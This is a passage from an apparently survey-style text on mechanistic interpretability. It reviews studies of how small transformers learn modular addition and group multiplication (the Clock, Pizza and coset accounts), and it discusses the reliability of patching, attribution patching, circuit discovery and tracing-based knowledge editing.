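Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with p = 113, which gives the same 12,769 input pairs as Casper's number-pair task. They used 30% of the pairs for training. The network memorised these first and got the others right only after around 10,000 passes over the training data, a delay that researchers call grokking. In the finished network, the score of class c is approximately

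score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

summed over a few whole numbers k, the key frequencies. (The network also gives each cosine its own weight, which the formula omits.) Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right class, because a + b − c is then a multiple of p. If w stands for 2πk/p, the network arrives at each term as follows:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same for b.
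2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb), and into sin(w(a+b)) by the matching identity.
3. The output weights hold cos(wc) and sin(wc) for every class. A weighted sum then gives cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc).

The second step requires multiplication, which attention can supply because a head multiplies values by attention weights and both depend on the input.

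Here are the scores for p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5:

| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With k = 1 alone, class 1 has the highest score by 0.38. Adding k = 2 raises the margin to 1.60, because the second frequency gives low scores to the two runners-up.

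With p = 113, a single frequency would leave a much smaller gap between the right class's score and the next best. For any frequency k, two wrong classes would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. For k = 14, these are the classes 8 away from the right one in either direction, but k = 35 gives both −0.990. The trained network has five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

### What the ablations support

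Nanda and colleagues tested the account by removing what the network should need if the account is correct, and then by removing everything else. They also replaced 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with formulas, each built from the sines and cosines of a single frequency. The "ten directions" in the table are directions in activation space, one for the cosine and one for the sine of each key frequency.

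| What changes | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00000024 |
| Formulas replace 433 neurons | 0.00000025 |
| MLP activations keep only the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| MLP activations lose the ten directions | 5.27 |
| Class scores keep only the key frequencies | 0.00000007 |

Without the ten directions, the network does worse than one that gives all 113 classes the same probability, which would have a loss of 4.73. Removing any one key frequency from the class scores also raised the loss significantly, but removing any other frequency did not. Four more networks, trained from different seeds, showed the same pattern.

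This is strong evidence that the answers depend on these frequencies, but weaker evidence about how the network gets from a and b to the cosine of their sum. Filtering the class scores changes only the output, and the ten directions lie just before it, so a network that computed the same cosines differently could pass both tests. The evidence for that earlier step is mostly descriptive. For instance, two of the four attention heads compute approximate products of sines and cosines, as the second step requires.

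### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers with p = 59. With ordinary attention, these also used the algorithm above, which they called the Clock because it adds angles as the hand of a clock does. When they fixed the attention weights at a constant, the network still classified every pair correctly, but it used a different algorithm, which they named the Pizza.

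Both algorithms place the numbers on a circle. The Clock moves around the edge, while the Pizza takes the midpoint of the two points, which usually lies inside the circle:

midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) · [cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)]

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. They can lie on either side of the centre, because the first factor can be negative. The network therefore has to work out which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices contains it. Absolute values are enough for this, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Setting t to w(a+b)/2 gives the cosine of w(a+b), and the absolute value removes the unwanted sign. ReLU neurons compute absolute values easily, so the network never has to multiply a value from a by a value from b. The class scores become

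score(c) = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. If they are nearly opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and the factor is close to zero. The next table compares the winning margins for three pairs that all sum to 1 modulo 7.

| Pair | Clock, k = 1 | Pizza, k = 1 | Clock, k = 1 and 2 | Pizza, k = 1 and 2 |
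|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 1.60 | 0.51 |
| 2 and 6 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 1.60 | 0.76 |

The numbers 2 and 6 are almost opposite on the first circle but adjacent on the second, so a second frequency helps the Pizza algorithm most on pairs like this one, where the first frequency is weakest.

Zhong and colleagues exposed this weakness in the trained networks by keeping a single circle in the embedding and ablating the rest. The network with constant attention then got 32.8% of pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. In the network with ordinary attention, accuracy did not depend on a − b. For one isolated circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

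They also measured how a class score responds to small changes in the vectors for a and b. A network that averages the two vectors should respond identically to both. On a scale where 100% means identical responses, the network with constant attention scored 99.37% and the other network scored 33.36%.

Ablating key frequencies would not have distinguished the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm. Keeping only the terms in a + b − c is equivalent to averaging the scores over all pairs with the same sum, and the extra factor in the Pizza's scores averages about 0.64. A Pizza network's filtered scores would therefore be about 64% of the Clock's, and every answer would still be right.

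### What decides which algorithm appears

To see when each algorithm arises, Zhong and colleagues varied the attention weights continuously from constant to fully learned. As attention grew stronger, the learned algorithm changed fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks required stronger attention for this change. But architecture does not fully determine the algorithm. One network of width 1,024 with ordinary attention learned the Pizza. Some networks may combine the two, with one circle working as a Clock and another as a Pizza.

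Clearly circular embeddings appeared in only 34.31% of the one-layer networks that learned the task, and in about 12% or less of those with two to four layers. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. But the strict cut-off for circularity required the embedding's four main directions to be almost pure waves, so a network that mixed two frequencies in one direction would fail even if it used the same algorithm.

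### Weak and strong universality

Nanda and colleagues' four additional networks all used the Clock algorithm, but with different key frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, for example, and another used 40, 44 and 53. All frequencies are equally good for a prime p, because multiplying every number by k modulo p preserves sums and turns frequency k into frequency 1. The random starting weights and training data presumably determine which ones a network uses. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same kind of algorithm in a network that is not a transformer, along with interventions on its weights that link the frequencies to its accuracy.

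*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the question to other groups. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third. One element changes nothing when combined with another, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. Addition modulo p is one example. Another is S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, combined by doing one rearrangement after the other. The network receives two elements and has to output their combination, so S5 gives a task with 120 classes.

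Their proposed algorithm uses representations. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to every element so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. The network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each class c by

score(c) = trace of ρ(a)·ρ(b)·ρ(c)⁻¹

where the trace is the sum of the entries on the matrix's diagonal. It is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when c is the right answer. For addition modulo p, the matrices are rotations by the angle wa, and the trace is 2·cos(w(a+b−c)). The Clock is thus a special case, with each frequency corresponding to one representation.

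In the main S5 network, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the class scores. The "sign" representation records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the "standard" representation uses 4-by-4 matrices. Ablating the standard representation of ab from the MLP raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, while ablating the part that represents a or b separately did not change it.

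Across seven groups, two architectures and four seeds each, Chughtai and colleagues found the same family of algorithms. But 50 seeds on S5 produced different sets of representations, and even different numbers of them. They use these results to separate two claims:

- Weak universality: networks trained on a task share underlying principles, but each carries them out with a somewhat arbitrary choice of features and circuits.
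- Strong universality: the same features and circuits arise in all networks trained in similar ways.

Their results support weak universality and are evidence against the strong form. The five networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with the same settings also fit this pattern, since they use the same algorithm but not the same frequencies. The Pizza is harder to classify, because whether it shares a principle with the Clock depends on how broadly one describes that principle.

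### Matrices or cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same set-up for S5 and S6 but reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except for the sign representation, whose matrices are just 1 and −1. They argue that the neurons instead test for membership of cosets.

One such coset contains the 24 rearrangements that move object 1 to place 5. Suppose the first rearrangement moves object 1 to place j, and the second moves whatever is in place i to place 5. Together they move object 1 to place 5 exactly when i = j. A neuron can detect this if it gives the five places different values, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and subtracts the value for i from the value for j. The difference is zero if the combined rearrangement belongs to the coset. A positive difference makes the neuron fire, which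 lowers the scores of those 24 classes relative to the others. The ReLU turns negative differences into zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. There are 25 pairs of object and place, and knowing which of them the combined rearrangement matches would identify it.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5. Over 99.2% of neurons, counting those in the networks for six objects, varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most were almost constant there. Removing the neurons that lacked this property left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128. They then intervened on the networks in ways chosen to break the proposed circuit or leave it intact:

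| Intervention | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Exchange the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% |

The last change also lowered the loss. The coset account predicts this, because an absolute value detects every nonzero difference, while a ReLU misses the negative ones. Stander and colleagues say the matrix account does not predict it. They add that most of the earlier evidence fits both accounts. For example, class scores would correlate with the traces if the network only counted the cosets that the right answer shares with each class.

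Other results in the table do less to distinguish between explanations. Exchanging the embeddings would ruin the performance of almost any network that had learned separate codes for its two inputs, whatever it did with them afterwards. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on a network for which they knew the coset explanation could not hold, and the results went in the same direction. This weakens the whole set of results as evidence for that explanation.

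### How far the accounts can be joined

Wu and colleagues argue that both groups had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons combine. Chughtai and colleagues treated the ReLU step as a black box. The coset account does not specify which values the neurons should assign to the different cosets, though some choices would make the network fail.

The proposed link is a finite set of vectors that each of a representation's matrices permutes. In the standard representation of S5, for example, the 120 matrices permute five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. A neuron's input from either element depends on where that element's matrix sends one of these points. The input is constant on a coset, because every permutation in the coset sends the point to the same place, and it belongs to a single representation. Wu and colleagues proved that any function with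 both properties must have this form.

Their account also explains why networks trained from different seeds learn the standard representation of S5 far more often than the other representation that uses 4-by-4 matrices. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of points in a set. The standard representation's smallest set has five points, so its circuit needs at least 25 neurons. The other's has ten points, so its circuit needs at least 100, and the hidden layer of Chughtai and colleagues' main network had only 128.

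To test the explanation, they turned it into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised network's. An explanation that captures the network well should give a high guarantee in less time than running every input. Over 100 networks trained on S5, the program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running all 14,400 pairs. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half, and inspection showed that many of those departed from the explanation. A program based on cosets alone guaranteed nothing for any network.

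A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation because it is hard to obtain by luck. A guarantee of zero is weaker evidence against one, because the program's assumptions may have been too pessimistic. Wu and colleagues think interventions on these networks have the opposite strengths and are better at refuting an explanation than confirming it, which matches the experience with causal scrubbing.

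Their account does not apply directly to addition modulo a prime p. The smallest set of points that the rotations rearrange has p members, so a complete circuit for p = 113 would need 113² = 12,769 neurons, but Nanda and colleagues' network has only 512. Wu and colleagues suggest that networks with missing pairs may approximate the full sum, as a few sample points can approximate an integral.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) looked for cosets in modular addition. When the modulus has factors, cosets can solve the task through the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For instance, the only number modulo 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. A prime has no factors to use, so McCracken and colleagues define approximate cosets, which are runs of neighbouring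 numbers on one of the network's circles. In the example with p = 7, frequency 1 gives positive scores to classes 0, 1 and 2, and frequency 2 gives them to classes 1, 4 and 5, so only class 1 gets a positive score from both.

They also derive how many frequencies this takes. For p = 113, their formula implies that four random frequencies have at least a 50% chance of scoring the right class more than 0.4 above every other class, when the right class scores 4. This fits the three to five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found. In trained networks with Clocks, Pizzas and plain MLPs, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. An MLP with one hidden layer and no trained embedding instead uses every available frequency.

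The unification succeeds for individual neurons, which respond in much the same way in Clock, Pizza and MLP networks once the numbers are relabelled. But the shared description leaves out the dependence on a − b, so it cannot be used to predict which pairs a network will get wrong when an experimenter isolates one circle. Predicting those errors still requires knowing whether the network uses the Clock or the Pizza. The mathematics also assumes that each neuron follows a single wave, and the extension to all groups is a conjecture. For S5, the coset results agree with this conjecture, but about half of Wu and colleagues' networks still lack a verified explanation.

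### Values that a probe finds but the answer does not use

In all these cases, mathematics suggested which intermediate values to look for. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, describe an arithmetic network in which such values were present but did not travel along the expected route. Their transformer receives a number N, a base B and a position D, and has to give the digit at that position when N is written in base B. Positions count from 0 on the right. In base 16, the number 255 has the digit 15 at position 1, because 255/16 is 15.9, which rounds down to 15. The general formula is

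digit = (whole part of N/B^D) mod B

Three 10-layer networks, trained from different seeds, answered 99.83% of held-out questions correctly on average. Linear probes suggested that the networks compute the formula in stages. At the token for D, a probe recovered B^D almost perfectly at the first layer and explained 96% of the variance in N/B^D two layers later. The remainder was easiest to recover near the end of the network, where the answer is produced.

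Darade and Thorat then replaced the D token's keys and values with those from another question, but only for attention from the output positions, and left the rest of the run alone. If the output positions were reading N/B^D from the D token, patching from a question with a different N should change the answer.

| How the donor question differs | Original answer kept | Donor's answer given |
|---|---|---|
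| Only in N | 100% | 0% |
| Only in B | 100% | 0% |
| Only in D | 0% | 99.84% |

The route therefore passes on which digit to report, but not the quotient that the probes found at the same token. Blocking attention from the output positions to the D token gave a compatible result. Blocking it in layers 4 to 9 barely reduced accuracy, but blocking it in the first two layers cut accuracy to 73.08%.

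The probes could already decode the intermediate values to a substantial degree from networks with random starting weights, in some cases nearly as well as after training, so part of their success did not come from training. Training made the values easier to decode, possibly as a side effect of the transformer applying the same weights at every token. A calculation that is useful at the output positions may also run at the D token, where the result is unused.

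A search for a sparse circuit found that N, B and D reach the output positions mostly by separate routes. Of the 18 routes found across three seeds, 17 appeared in all three circuits, which averaged 93.40% accuracy with everything else blocked. The seeds agree more closely on routes than networks trained on modular addition do on frequencies. But a route here means only that one token position reads from another, so the seeds could share routes while using different heads or features.

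Darade and Thorat leave open the possibility that the network carries out the staged calculation. They did not analyze what happens at the output positions once the three inputs arrive, and the division could still take place there.

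## How the result depends on inputs, metrics and the kind of patch

Retraining a network on modular addition changes its key frequencies, but tracing results can differ even for a single trained network if the researcher changes the inputs, the measure of the output or the kind of patch. In the speaker network, using a second pair of recordings changed the ranking of the attention heads. Most of the systematic evidence comes from language models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. Much of it should hold for classifiers too, because the differences come from averaging, cut-offs and the shape of the softmax curve, which aren't specific to language. Small classifiers avoid some of the problems because an experimenter can test everything.

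### How much an effect varies between inputs

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much a patch's effect varies across inputs. They patched the connections between components in GPT-2 small one at a time, on the John-and-Mary task and on Greater-Than, in which the model completes a date range with a later year. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was often close to half the mean effect.

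Averaging over inputs reduces this variation. If the mean effect is 1 and the standard deviation 0.5, a single pair of inputs is typically off by about 0.5, and an average over 100 pairs by about 0.05. That's accurate enough to distinguish strong connections from weak ones. But circuit discovery also needs a cut-off, and small errors can change which connections are kept. Suppose the weakest connection that should be kept has a true mean of 1.00 and the strongest that should be dropped has 0.95. With 100 independent pairs, the two averages will be in the wrong order about 24% of the time. Fast approximations to patching, which most automated methods use, had standard deviations that often exceeded the mean. With a standard deviation of 1, the order would be wrong 36% of the time.

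The researchers tested an approximate circuit-discovery method on three models and three tasks, rerunning it on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, drawn with replacement from the original examples. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared 56% of the connections that appeared in either. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if this overlap exceeds 80%.

The average overlap was 79% for newly generated datasets and 80% for paraphrased prompts. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the general mechanism is more stable than its individual connections. However, resampling is meant to imitate the variation between fresh datasets, so it should give a similar overlap, and its 56% may be too low.

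Settings of the discovery method can matter even more. In a version of Llama with about a billion parameters, two Greater-Than circuits found with different values of two settings had 28 and 10 connections and shared only three. Yet they were about equally faithful, disagreeing with the full model on 19% and 20% of inputs. On the John-and-Mary task, some circuits in the same model overlapped by as little as 7%. That is less informative because every one of them gave the wrong answer on at least 69% of inputs, and circuits that don't reproduce a behaviour can't be rival explanations of it.

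Some small classifiers, such as the XOR and modular-addition networks, have so few inputs that a researcher can test them all and avoid sampling error. A patch's effect can still vary between inputs, and this variation may be the most useful part of the result. For example, the Pizza algorithm is weak on particular values of a − b, which distinguishes it from the Clock algorithm, and an average over all pairs would hide this. Researchers can't test every possible input to a network that takes recordings or images, so they need to repeat a result from one or two pairs on many more.

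### One task, several circuits

A larger dataset doesn't help if the network handles different parts of it in different ways. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed this by mixing addition with entity binding, a task in which the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on entity binding, on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a model with the whole circuit ablated. A circuit discovered on an equal mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. It shared 28% of its connections with both single-task circuits, 15% with only the addition circuit and 55% with only the entity-binding circuit. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that a circuit contains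 a single mechanism.

They then made 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter while keeping the task the same. For each pair of variants, they tested whether the circuit found on the first was about as faithful on the second as the second variant's own circuit. They counted a transfer as failed only if the shortfall exceeded measurement noise.

| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Works neither way |
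|---|---|---|---|
| John-and-Mary | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions, but 172 of the 272 individual transfers succeeded. Three-quarters of the pairs came from entity binding. Some failures were large. In one model, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

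*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a contrasting case. The task was always to continue a sequence of words that appeared earlier in the prompt, and the researchers varied only how common the words were in the model's training data. They extracted 75 circuits from five models, three for each combination of model and word-frequency range. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, a core of connections shared by most frequency ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

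This negative result is convincing only if the tests could have detected a real difference. To check, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy the answer from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table, depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that six of these networks used different components for the two tasks, and the same tests detected the difference. The conclusion still covers only connections between whole components, so a model might use different features for rare and common words within one head.

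These studies are compatible, because asking about a different box may well require a different computation, while replacing a common word with a rare one need not. In both studies, the informative test was to run each circuit on the other inputs. Overlap alone would have been misleading, because in Rai and colleagues' experiments its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way.

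The test can also overstate a circuit's accuracy. Some evaluations keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit includes any of them, instead of only the connections that the search selected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Class 1 in the digit classifier is a known mixture of this kind, with some images like the handwritten 1 and others like its inverse. A circuit found on all of class 1 would include both groups of detectors and score well, but it would not show that most images need only one group. Splitting a class into kinds of input before tracing is as useful for classifiers as it is for language models. Rai and colleagues suggest finding the split automatically by grouping examples on which the same connections have large estimated effects.

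### Where probability runs out of room

Zhang and Nanda gave an early warning that the choice of metric can hide components. The problem is easiest to see with two classes. Suppose that the corrupted run has a logit difference of D = −3.5, which gives the clean answer a probability of 0.029. One head would raise D by 2 if restored, and another would lower it by 2:

| Head restored | D | Probability of clean answer | Change in probability |
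|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.5 | 0.029 | – |
| Helpful head | −1.5 | 0.182 | +0.153 |
| Harmful head | −5.5 | 0.004 | −0.025 |

The two heads have equal and opposite effects on D, but the helpful head's effect on probability is six times larger. The probability can't fall by more than 0.029, however harmful a head is.

In GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary task, head 11.10 pushes the model away from the right name, but Zhang and Nanda detected it only when they measured logit difference instead of probability. The right name had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, and restoring the head lowered it by 0.022. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average head's, which here required a fall of at least 0.027. When they replaced all the names in the prompt with unrelated ones, the right name's probability dropped to 0.0005.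 They then detected neither of the model's two known harmful heads using probability, but still detected both using logit difference.

This applies directly to classifiers, which use the same softmax function. With more than two classes, though, the logit difference compares the right class with only one other class, so it can miss changes in the rest. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, covers every class in a single number.

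### Noise, swaps and windows

The corrupted input matters as much as the metric. Zhang and Nanda compared adding random noise with swapping in a real alternative, such as another landmark, on 145 pairs of factual prompts. With noise, restoring MLPs in GPT-2 XL produced the clear peak in the middle layers that led Meng and colleagues to propose that facts are stored there. With swaps, the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out. But swaps gave sharper peaks than noise on some arithmetic problems in another model.

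The results may differ partly because noise does more than remove information. On normal John-and-Mary prompts, the heads that copy the answer give the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. When the experimenters swapped the names, these heads attended to the other name but otherwise behaved as usual. Adding noise instead made the heads split their attention, giving one name 0.26 and the other 0.21. Restoring a group of earlier heads that steer this attention recovered 104% of the lost logit difference after a swap but only 49% after noise, because the noise had disrupted parts of the mechanism that the patch did not repair.

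Noise can push a classifier into unfamiliar states in the same way, so real inputs are a safer source of corruption. The experimenter still has to decide how the original and corrupted inputs should differ. On the John-and-Mary task, corrupting the second mention of John missed most of the three main copying heads, while corrupting the first mentions of both names found all three with almost every technique. Similarly, deleting a shape from an image and moving it would test different parts of a network that counts shapes.

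Meng and colleagues also restored several neighbouring MLP layers at once. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring the layers one by one and adding up the effects. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak from joint restoration was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the peak from the summed effects. The layers may work together, or restoring all of them may stop corrupted information from re-entering between them. Either way, the peak measures the effect of restoring the whole window and can't be attributed to the layer at its centre.

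### Estimating patches from gradients

Patching every component separately takes at least one run per component, which is too slow for some large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how the output responds to small changes inside the network. If a is a component's current activation and a′ its replacement, then

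estimated effect = gradient · (a′ − a)

where the gradient is the rate at which the output measure changes as the activation moves away from a. The estimate is exact if the output changes along a straight line. On a curve, the rate at the starting point may be a poor guide to the whole change.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series, which describes how fast the gradient itself changes:

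corrected effect = gradient · (a′ − a) + ½ · (a′ − a)ᵀ H (a′ − a)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The calculation needs only the product of H with one vector, which takes one more backward pass. For large patches, they divide the path from a to a′ into steps and apply the formula at each step.

A two-class probability shows why the steps matter. In this table, a patch raises the logit difference D by 4 from two different starting points:

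| Change in D | True change in probability | Gradient only | One correction | Correction in four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to 0 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| −1 to 3 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 1.51 | 0.71 |

In the first row, the curve starts almost flat, so the gradient misses most of the change. In the second row, the curve bends upwards at first, then levels off. One correction extends the early bend too far and predicts a change of 1.51, which is impossible for a probability. Measuring D instead would make the gradient exact here, because this patch adds a fixed amount to D. In a real network, any remaining error would come from the network's own layers.

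Similar failures occurred in trained models. Zhang and Wang patched attention heads and calculated the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Correction in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, John-and-Mary | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, John-and-Mary | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
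| Llama-3.1-8B, John-and-Mary | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

A single correction reduced the error in 13 of 14 combinations of model and task. The exception was Pythia-410M on the John-and-Mary task, where it increased the error, but five steps undid the increase. Errors on factual recall were still 32% to 64% across the models after five steps. The stepwise estimate should approach the true effect as the steps get smaller, so errors this large suggest either very sharp bends or some other problem.

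Most of the curvature comes from the layers after the patched component. For MLP neurons, Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's activation function, with almost no correlation between the two. Corrections based only on the neuron's own curvature therefore made the estimates worse. They also used the size of the correction relative to the original estimate as a warning sign. They flagged one GPT-2 head this way, which ranks 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching. The correction moved it to 12th.

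For small classifiers, the simplest solution is to patch every component instead of approximating. The correction may also fail in simple networks such as the digit classifier, because a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so the correction adds nothing when the output measure is a logit difference. In the two-unit AND network, for instance, changing both units from 0 to 1 raises D by 4, but the gradient and second derivatives are zero at the starting point, so the estimated effect is zero with or without the correction.

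### Does an effect survive a change elsewhere?

Suppose that patching a head moves the logit difference by 0.5. If an earlier head changes, the same patch may move it by a different amount. Kadu and colleagues showed that single patches can miss this kind of interaction, but people who use circuits to predict behaviour often assume that the effect will stay the same.

A small invented example shows why. Component A outputs a, and a later component B outputs b. Left alone, B copies A, so b = a. Two formulas for the output Y are under consideration:

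| Intervention | a | b | Y = a + b | Y = a + b + a·(b − a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 and let B recompute | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Set B to 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Set A to 1 and hold B at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 and B to 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The formulas agree on the first three rows, which are the only ones that ordinary patching produces. They would agree for any other values in those rows too, because the extra term is zero whenever a = 0 or b = a. The last two rows are the missing experiments. Together with the clean run and the patch to B, they give the four-point contrast:

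contrast = Y(both changed) − Y(only A changed, B held) − Y(only B changed) + Y(neither changed)

For the first formula, this is 4 − 1 − 3 + 0 = 0, because B adds 3 whatever the value of A. For the second, it is 6 − 0 − 3 + 0 = 3, because B adds 3 when A is unchanged and 6 when A is 1. If B is not held in place, it recomputes after the patch to A, and the experimenter also measures A's effect through B.

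How easily an interaction can go undetected by single patches depends on how A influences B. If the influence is linear, as here, even a simple product of the two activations can go undetected. Kadu and colleagues prove that for an idealised normalisation layer, only polynomial terms of degree five or more can go undetected, and for an idealised softmax, no polynomial term can. Connections in trained models aren't perfectly linear, so single patches usually give some evidence of the interaction, but it may be very weak. In 171 of 185 runs on three language models, patching both components made the relevant interaction more than ten times as visible (in mean square).

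Estimating missing results from single patches can produce large errors. On the John-and-Mary task, a cubic formula fitted to single patches predicted the contrast with a median error of 7.45 logits, while predicting zero had an error of 0.010. Zero worked well because the effect of the heads that copy the name barely depends on the earlier heads that steer them. The median change was small, but individual cases varied more, and the largest change in the median run was 17.4% of the effect's typical size. A second experiment on 24 new prompts also found small contrasts, within limits set in advance.

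That test holds the copying head's output at chosen values, so it doesn't measure whether the earlier heads change that output, which is their main role in the published circuit. The planned comparison with unrelated heads was also inconclusive, because most of their contrasts were too close to rounding error.

The 200 neurons in the digit network contribute additively to the class scores, so the contrast between any two is zero when the measure is the logit difference. No experiment is needed to establish this. A zero contrast is not guaranteed for components in different layers.

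### The best place to edit

Meng and colleagues designed ROME on the assumption that the place where tracing finds a fact stored should be a good place to change it. ROME edits the weights of one MLP layer so that a language model gives a new answer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption on 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, by tracing each fact, editing it at several different layers and comparing the results.

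At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

Those percentages are less striking than they look. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance must come from the poor results at that layer. But Hase and colleagues found further evidence for the conclusion when they tried erasing facts, reinforcing them and using other editing methods. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

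They conclude that tracing finds where information passes on a particular input, while an edit only has to change the output and can do so by overriding that information elsewhere. The same applies to classifiers. Adding a large enough constant to one class score makes a network choose that class for every image, even though the constant contains no information about any image.

Later work mostly supports this distinction. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found that the best layers to edit overlap with those that tracing identifies but are not identical, so it chose layers by trying edits directly. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing located the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. Researchers still use tracing to choose layers, as *Moir* (2026) does to select a range for each model.

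In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), editing the layers chosen by tracing worked better than editing the last three layers on four of five measures. The largest gain, from 70.90 to 75.01, was in how well edits generalised on a fine-grained test. But ROME did worst at the last layer in GPT-J, so this is an easy comparison. Comparing against a fixed choice of early or middle layers would better test whether tracing each model adds anything.

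### Testing the tests

Editing is a poor check on tracing if the two measure different things. Networks with a built-in mechanism allow a more direct check. InterpBench is a collection of small transformers, each supplied with the circuit it is meant to implement. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ten of these networks, all with categorical outputs, and four language tasks whose circuits other researchers had already described.

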